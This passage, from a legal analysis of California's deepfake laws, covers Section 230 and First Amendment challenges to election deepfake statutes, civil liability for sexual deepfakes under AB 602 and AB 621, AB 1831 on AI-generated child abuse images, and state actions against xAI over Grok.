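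Unlike Yahoo, which had made a promise to Barnes, X and Rumble had promised nothing to the candidates whom AB 2655 protected. California's argument would also exempt the strictest laws from Section 230. A state could order platforms to remove all defamatory posts, so long as it left them no choice.

The state also compares platforms to distributors, arguing that if it can forbid a bookstore to knowingly sell child sexual abuse material, it can require a platform to act on a deepfake once someone reports it. X Corp. replies that Section 230 does not cover bookstores, and that AB 2655 required only reckless disregard, not actual knowledge. It adds that most federal appeals courts to consider the question have applied Section 230 to distributors as well as publishers. The Ninth Circuit has not decided that question, which leaves California some room to argue otherwise. But the comparison is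 also weak because a bookseller can stop selling illegal material without having to check, as a platform would, whether a politician really said something.

### Monitoring

California next relies on *Calise*, in which the Ninth Circuit said that Section 230 bars claims that would require a service to monitor other people's content. The state argues that AB 2655 required platforms only to respond to reports, not to search for deepfakes.

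The description is mostly right, although the duty to identify copies of removed fakes makes it less certain. X Corp. argues that even the reporting system was a form of monitoring, which stretches the meaning of the word. The case law gives it a better answer, because *Calise* itself describes taking down other people's content as publishing, and the Ninth Circuit has never made monitoring the only test.

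Two other Ninth Circuit rulings distinguish duties that require platforms to monitor, change or remove users' posts from duties that do not. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), the court upheld a rule against processing bookings for unlicensed home rentals, because rental websites could comply without changing what users had posted. In *Doe 1 v. Twitter* (2025), a case about child sexual abuse material, it rejected claims based on duties that Twitter could have met only by removing posts, but allowed a claim based on a duty that required neither monitoring nor removal.

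That distinction works against California on AB 2655's removal and labeling duties, because a platform could not comply without changing users' content. *Doe 1* helps the state more on the reporting form. A law that required only a form and a reply would leave every post unchanged and might survive (c)(1). But AB 2655 used its form to trigger removal and labeling.

### Duties created by a statute

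The state's remaining argument is that a platform would be liable for breaking AB 2655, and that a duty to obey a statute differs from a publisher's duty. It cites *A.B. v. Salesforce* (2024), in which a different federal appeals court let people sue Salesforce under a law against knowingly benefiting from sex trafficking.

X Corp. points out that Salesforce could have obeyed that law by not selling its software to a company involved in trafficking, without editing or removing anyone's posts. By contrast, in *Calise*, the Ninth Circuit barred a claim under California's unfair competition statute over fraudulent advertisements on Meta's platforms, but allowed contract claims to continue. A claim therefore cannot avoid Section 230 just because it comes from a statute.

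In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2024), a federal judge in Texas rejected almost the same argument as California's. Texas had told social media companies to filter certain material from minors' accounts and argued that their liability came from disobeying the law. The judge said this reasoning would nullify Section 230, because any state could rewrite a claim the section forbids as a statutory duty. The argument is California's weakest, because Section 230 expressly bars liability under inconsistent state laws, and that bar would mean little if breaking a state law did not count.

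California also warns that a loss could endanger its other removal laws, including one on child sexual abuse material and one on advertisements for unlicensed hemp products. It also cites the federal Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove certain intimate images. X Corp. correctly answers that Section 230 does not preempt other federal laws. It says the other California laws are not part of this case and involve simpler judgments, but this answer is less satisfying because Section 230 contains no exception for state removal laws that are easy to apply.

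Legislative staff hoped that AB 2655 might survive because it allowed only injunctions, not damages. That argument is not among the three that X Corp.'s brief attributes to the state.

### AB 2839 and the First Amendment

Even if California won on Section 230, AB 2655 would still have to survive a First Amendment challenge. Mendez's rulings on AB 2839 suggest that it would not, at least in his court.

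AB 2839 prohibited people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive election content with malice. It defined that content in nearly the same words as AB 2655. Kohls asked for a preliminary injunction the day after he sued. Mendez granted it on October 2, 2024, leaving only a provision on audio recordings in force. On August 29, 2025, he ruled that AB 2839 fails strict scrutiny.

He found that the law singled out speech about candidates, officials and voting, and that it discriminated by viewpoint because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. States may punish some false statements, such as fraud and defamation, but these usually require a concrete injury. AB 2839 required only that a fake be "reasonably likely" to cause harm, including harm as vague as damage to a candidate's "electoral prospects".

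AB 2655 used both phrases. California also conceded to Judge Mendez that AB 2655 restricts speech based on its content and must pass strict scrutiny. The law was milder in that it exempted parody without requiring a label and did not allow damages, but harsher in that it required platforms to delete posts, even those posted in good faith.

Alliance Defending Freedom asks the Ninth Circuit to strike down AB 2655 on First Amendment grounds too, and X Corp. joins the request but does not argue the point itself. The group says California could use less restrictive means, such as teaching media literacy or relying on other users to correct false posts. It also argues that the state has not shown that the content the law targets ever deceived a voter. California's expert conceded that research on how political deepfakes affect viewers is "limited" and agreed that media literacy helps people recognize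 them.

Christopher Lucas, an expert for the plaintiffs and a co-author of the 2025 study on the credibility of political deepfakes, told the court that concern about the effects of such deepfakes is "speculative". Under strict scrutiny the state has to prove its case, so a lack of research hurts California more than its opponents.

The Harris video also shows why the plaintiffs call the law vague. At the August 2025 hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the video was materially deceptive under AB 2839, only that one could argue it either way. A platform would have struggled to decide within 72 hours if the state could not do so after a year of litigation.

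California did not appeal the AB 2839 ruling, according to Alliance Defending Freedom. In January 2026 a federal judge in Hawaii blocked a similar law there. California might therefore gain little by winning on Section 230. The agreement with the creators would end, their constitutional claims would revive, and the Ninth Circuit could send the case back to Mendez.

Berman, who has complained about the courts' rulings, did not try to revive AB 2655 in his 2026 election deepfake bill.

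### Minnesota's law

X Corp. is also challenging Minnesota's election deepfake law. It filed *X Corp. v. Ellison* in federal court there in April 2025, again relying on Section 230 and the First Amendment. The law makes it a crime to spread certain deepfakes before an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Unlike AB 2655, it does not require platforms to set up a reporting system or add labels, but X Corp. argues that a platform could be prosecuted for leaving a user's post up. The criminal penalties do not automatically protect the law from Section 230, because Section 230's general exception for criminal law covers only federal crimes.

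## Sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse images

Berman's laws on sexual images have met much less opposition than his election laws. AB 602 (2019) lets people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves. AB 621 (2025), which Berman wrote with Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, extends that liability to businesses that help deepfake pornography sites operate. AB 1831 (2024) is a criminal law on AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

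### AB 602 and the right to sue

AB 602 created a civil claim against anyone who makes and intentionally discloses a sexual deepfake, and against anyone who discloses one made by someone else. In its original form, the law made creators liable if they knew, or reasonably should have known, that the person shown had not consented to the deepfake's creation or disclosure. People who only disclosed a deepfake were liable only if they actually knew that the person shown had not consented to its creation, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 621* (2025).

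To consent, the person must knowingly sign a plain-language agreement that describes the material in general terms. They can withdraw consent within three business days, unless they had at least 72 hours to review the agreement or their lawyer, agent or manager approved it in writing.

The law exempts people who disclose the material to report a crime, to carry out law enforcement duties or to present it in legal proceedings. It also exempts material of legitimate public concern, work of political or newsworthy value, and commentary that the state or federal constitution protects. Under the law, a deepfake is not newsworthy just because the person it depicts is famous.

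Labeling a sexual deepfake as fake is no defense, unlike labeling an election deepfake under AB 730. The current text in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) makes this explicit. The difference makes sense because a fake video of a candidate misleads only people who believe it, while a sexual deepfake can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake.

A successful plaintiff can recover the defendant's profits, punitive damages and legal fees, and obtain an injunction. She can also claim her actual losses, including emotional distress, or choose statutory damages, which a court sets within a fixed range. A plaintiff must sue within three years of when she discovered the deepfake or should have discovered it.

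AB 602 does not help people depicted in deepfakes that stay private, because it requires disclosure, which it defines as making the material available to the public. Sam Dordulian, a lawyer who represents victims, described one such case to CalMatters (2026). His client, a nanny, alleges that her employer used her Instagram photos to make sexual images of her, and that she found the images on his iPad. Since she could not use the deepfake law, she had to rely on older claims such as negligence and emotional distress. AB 621 generally did not extend the law to private deepfakes.

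### What AB 621 changed

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sponsored AB 621. He had sued several large deepfake pornography websites in August 2024 and complained that existing law did not cover the companies that kept such sites running. AB 621 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill establishing civil liability for non-consensual digitised sexually explicit material*.

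| | AB 602 | After AB 621 |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Audiovisual works | Visual or audiovisual works, including still images |
| Sharing someone else's deepfake | Liable if they knew there was no consent | Liable if they knew or should have known |
| Deepfakes of minors | No separate rule | Liable if they knew or should have known the person was a minor, whatever the consent |
| Helping others violate the law | Not covered | Liable for knowingly facilitating or recklessly aiding it |
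| Who may sue | The person shown | Also the attorney general and local public attorneys |
| Statutory damages | $1,500 to $30,000, or up to $150,000 with malice | $1,500 to $50,000, or up to $250,000 with malice |

AB 621 defines a "deepfake pornography service" as a website, app or other service whose primary purpose is to create sexual deepfakes. The law treats the operator of such a service as both creating and disclosing the material. It also presumes the operator knew there was no consent, unless the operator produces written proof of consent. A notice forbidding users to make deepfakes without consent does not protect the operator.

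The 30-day rule applies to businesses that supply such a service, including web hosts and payment processors. A victim's notice must name the deepfake site, describe what the business does for it and include the victim's contact details. Suppose a victim sends a payment company this notice on March 1, with evidence that the company is processing payments for an illegal deepfake site. If the company has not taken all necessary steps to stop by March 31, a court will presume that it knowingly facilitated or recklessly aided the violations. The company can try to rebut the presumption, and a court can extend the deadline to protect a police investigation.

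Public attorneys can seek $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the violation was malicious, without proving that anyone suffered harm. They previously relied on California's unfair competition law, which allows only $2,500 per violation and no legal fees, according to the California Assembly's *AB 621* (2025). Public enforcement may matter more to victims than the higher damages, because they are often unable or unwilling to sue.

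TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that AB 621 did not define who "provides a service" to a deepfake site. It warned that the law might cover electric utilities, landlords or cleaning contractors, and that a supplier could owe damages for harm the site had caused. It also warned that an anonymous telephone call might count as notice. The final text largely resolves this last concern by requiring notices to go through a company's designated channel if the company displays one prominently. But it still does not specify how closely a supplier must be connected to the site, so courts will have to decide.

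Karin Lang and Neda Saghafi, lawyers at a California firm, predicted that the law would force platforms to reconsider business models that profit from such images (Lang and Saghafi (2026), in *Assembly Bill 621*). That is likely for suppliers of deepfake sites but less likely for social networks, because AB 621 exempts conduct that Section 230 protects.

The Assembly passed the bill 78 to 0. Two Senate committees also approved it unanimously, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 621* (2025).

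### The gap in the law on child abuse images

Before AB 1831, California prosecutors had to prove that CSAM depicted a real child. Ventura County District Attorney Erik Nasarenko said his office had received images that it first thought showed real people. It could not file charges once it learned that AI had generated them, because the law had a "dramatic void" (Nasarenko, quoted in KCLU's *New legislation signed into California law to protect children from abuse*).

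State law was also weak on altered pictures of real children. In *People v. Gerber* (2011), a California appeals court held that the possession law applied only if a real child had engaged in or simulated the conduct shown. It also held that the First Amendment protected possession of altered images that were neither obscene nor the product of abuse.

Kaylin Hayman, a former Disney actress from Ventura County, became the leading witness for AB 1831. A man in Pennsylvania had made child sexual abuse material with her likeness, and she testified at his federal trial. He received a 14-year sentence, according to the Ventura County District Attorney's *Legislation Outlawing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Signed into Law* (2024). Hayman, then a teenager, told her story to the Assembly's public safety committee on April 9, 2024.

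Her case shows that federal prosecutors could already act. But states handle many child exploitation cases, as the head of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children pointed out in support of the bill, so a gap in state law could leave some offenders unpunished.

Nasarenko's office was inconsistent about the size of the legal gap. It told a Senate committee that existing law prohibited CSAM depicting an identifiable child, but after the signing it said that California law had not covered the images of Hayman. *Gerber* supports the second statement, although the first may have referred to federal law.

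Berman argued that child sexual abuse material (CSAM) should be illegal whether or not AI generated it. He also said, in the Office of Assemblymember Marc Berman's *California Criminalizes AI-Enabled Child Sexual Abuse*, that AI systems learn to produce such material from pictures of real abuse, "revictimizing those children all over again". A 2023 Stanford study partly supports this argument. It found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM in common training datasets, and outside reviewers later confirmed many of them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1831* (2024). The finding is a good reason to clean up the datasets, but it does not show that every AI system learned from images of abuse or connect a particular generated image to a particular child.

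### Constitutional limits

The Supreme Court allows states to ban CSAM that depicts real children even if it is not obscene. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), it reasoned that making such material abuses a child and that circulating it continues the harm.

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court refused to extend that rule to images with no real child and struck down a federal ban on images that merely appeared to show a minor. The government had argued that such images could encourage abusers, and that improving technology would make it harder to prove that a picture showed a real child. The Court found neither argument sufficient, as the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 1831* (2024) explains.

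The legislature used a version of the first argument to justify AB 1831, citing research that links viewing CSAM with physical abuse of children. This correlation does not show that viewing the images causes abuse, and the 2002 ruling makes it a legally risky basis for a ban.

States can still ban obscene images, whether or not they show a real child. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if it meets all three parts of a test:

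- An average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest, meaning an unhealthy interest in sex.
- It depicts sexual conduct specified by state law in a patently offensive way.
- As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

### What AB 1831 punishes

AB 1831 follows these rulings. Prosecutors must prove that an image is obscene if no real child was involved, but not if it is CSAM made with a real child. The law covers both digitally altered and AI-generated material, and applies only if the defendant knew what the material depicts.

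The new possession offense in the California Legislature's *California AB 1831 (Child Pornography Crimes)* (2024) applies to obscene matter showing someone who appears to be under 18. It is a felony, punishable by state prison or up to a year in county jail, a fine of up to $2,500, or both. A person with certain earlier convictions faces two, four or six years in prison.

Distribution carries different penalties:

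- Distributing the material to an adult can bring up to a year in county jail, a fine of up to $2,000, or both, or a term in state prison.
- Distributing it to a minor is a felony.
- Distributing it for money is a felony with a prison term of two, three or six years, a fine of up to $100,000, or both.

The distribution provisions also apply to people who produce the material or bring it into California intending to distribute it. Someone who makes an image only for himself would face a possession charge instead. Berman's description of the law as a ban on creation is fair in practice, since anyone who makes an image normally possesses it.

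The possession offense covers more than AI-generated images. An older exception for drawings, figurines and statues applies only to the provision on real children, so an obscene drawing could violate the new provision.

The law is less clear on altered images like those of Hayman. In its provisions on real children, AB 1831 kept the phrase "personally engaging in", which the *Gerber* court had interpreted narrowly. To avoid that problem, a prosecutor can try to prove that the altered image is obscene.

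AB 1831 could take effect only if a companion bill, SB 1381, took effect by January 1, 2025. Newsom signed AB 1831 on September 29, 2024, and the two laws together extended California's statutes on child sexual abuse material to AI-generated material.

### The ACLU's objection and the amendments

ACLU California Action, the American Civil Liberties Union's lobbying group in the state, opposed AB 1831 unless Berman amended it. The group said the bill's distribution provisions would ban AI-generated material that was not obscene and involved no real child. It also objected that they would cover material depicting adults who looked younger than 18, even if it was not obscene.

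Berman replied that the bill already limited its ban on images without a real child to obscene ones. He accepted an Assembly committee's amendment that limited the phrase "appears to be a person under 18" to images made with computers or AI. The Assembly then passed the bill 71 to 0.

The ACLU's first objection was partly right. In June, Senate staff noticed that the distribution provisions required only that an AI-generated image lack serious value, which is one of the three parts of the obscenity test. They said it was unclear whether the wording complied with the First Amendment. The final text replaced it with "any obscene matter", which California law defines using all three parts of the test.

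The final possession offense does not limit "appears to be" to computer-made images, so it could apply to an obscene picture of a young-looking adult. The ACLU's complaint about material that is not obscene does not apply to this offense, because it requires obscenity.

### Private possession and *United States v. Anderegg*

Requiring that the images be obscene solves only part of the constitutional problem. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that people have a right to possess obscene material in their own homes. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court made an exception for CSAM that depicts real children, but it has not extended that exception to images without a real child.

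On August 25, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied these rulings to AI-generated images in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*. The government had charged Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring them to a minor. It conceded that the images did not depict a real child. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge, and the Seventh Circuit agreed that *Stanley* and *Free Speech Coalition* required the dismissal. The other three charges remain.

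The judges had "some concerns" about the limits the Supreme Court had set, now that AI images can look real, but said they could not change them. One judge wrote separately that more guidance from the Supreme Court would help courts, according to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026). In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (2026), Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called for changing the exception for private possession.

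*Stanley* binds California courts, although *Anderegg* does not. AB 1831's possession offense resembles the federal one and has no exception for the home. A Californian accused only of privately keeping an obscene image with no real child could therefore make the same argument, with a good chance of success. The ruling does not protect people who distribute the images.

In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, another federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, rejected a First Amendment challenge by a man convicted of receiving obscene images of fictional children. The two cases do not directly conflict, because *Seaton* concerned receiving images and the other concerned possessing them. But the distinction may give little protection in practice, since many people who keep such images at home first received them.

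### Grok and enforcement since 2025

The most prominent use of these laws so far has been against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. In December 2025 its chatbot, Grok, began offering image generation and editing to all users of X. Reports soon followed that people were using it to sexualize pictures of women and children without consent.

Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation on January 14, 2026, the first by a US state (Miller (2026), in *Calif. to probe X's Grok chatbot*). Two days later, he sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing sexual deepfakes and CSAM. The letter was not a court order or a criminal charge, but it cited the civil law that AB 621 had just strengthened and the criminal statutes that AB 1831 had amended. Bonta gave xAI five days to confirm what steps it was taking, according to the California Attorney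 General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026).

Dordulian said that X and xAI appeared to be violating AB 621, and Bauer-Kahan said the law was written for this kind of situation. The case against xAI is plausible, but Grok has many uses, so it is probably not a "deepfake pornography service", and Bonta could not rely on the presumptions that apply to one. The law also covers only nudity and specified sexual acts, not pictures of people in swimwear.

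Bonta's case looks strongest where Grok posted an image publicly on X, because the same company's system both made and disclosed it, and weaker where Grok sent an image privately to the user who requested it. Section 230 may be less of an obstacle than it was for AB 2655, since legislative staff argued that it does not protect companies that help create unlawful content. xAI could reply that its users were responsible for what they requested.

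Bonta's demand about CSAM went further than AB 1831. According to his office's summary, xAI had to stop creating any image of someone who appeared to be under 18 engaging in sexual conduct. AB 1831 covers such an image only if it is obscene or involved a real child.

In January, xAI said it now rejected requests for sexualized images of real people. In February, Bonta said he was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped. He said xAI had deflected responsibility and still allowed paying subscribers to generate some sexual content, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

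Private plaintiffs have also sued xAI. A proposed class action filed in Northern California on January 23 accused the company of failing to install safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). In what appears to be the same case, four people were suing under pseudonyms in San José that summer. xAI asked the judge to move the case to Texas, the venue specified in X's terms for users' lawsuits, and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. The judge let the plaintiffs remain anonymous, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026).

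Oregon and Virginia sued Musk's companies under their consumer protection laws on November 23, 2026. Virginia alleged that the companies misled the public about Grok's safeguards and that users could still make sexual images of real people through a separate app and website, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). The company replied that it had promptly tightened its protections and that people who misused Grok should face prosecution (Rankin, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, 2026). Bonta does not appear to have sued them by then.

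### Why these laws met less resistance

The laws on sexual images regulate speech that has less constitutional protection than most election deepfakes, or none. Obscenity and CSAM made with real children fall outside the First Amendment, while election deepfakes are often political speech, which courts protect most strongly. AB 602 and AB 621 also cover images of adults that are not obscene, but both bills depend on whether an identifiable person consented, which a court can usually decide more easily than whether a video is parody or would damage a candidate's prospects.

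Technology companies also faced less risk from AB 1831, which punishes individuals and gives platforms no new duty to review posts. TechNet, Microsoft and Snap all supported it. The following year, TechNet opposed AB 621, which made suppliers of deepfake sites liable. It seems to have objected to private lawsuits, since it offered to accept heavy penalties if only public attorneys could sue suppliers.

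Courts could strike down some provisions despite the near-unanimous votes. Legislative staff wrote that courts had "consistently held" that sexual deepfakes lack full constitutional protection, but the staff named no case. If a court applied strict scrutiny to AB 602, the state could argue that the law's consent rule and its exemptions for news and commentary make it narrow.
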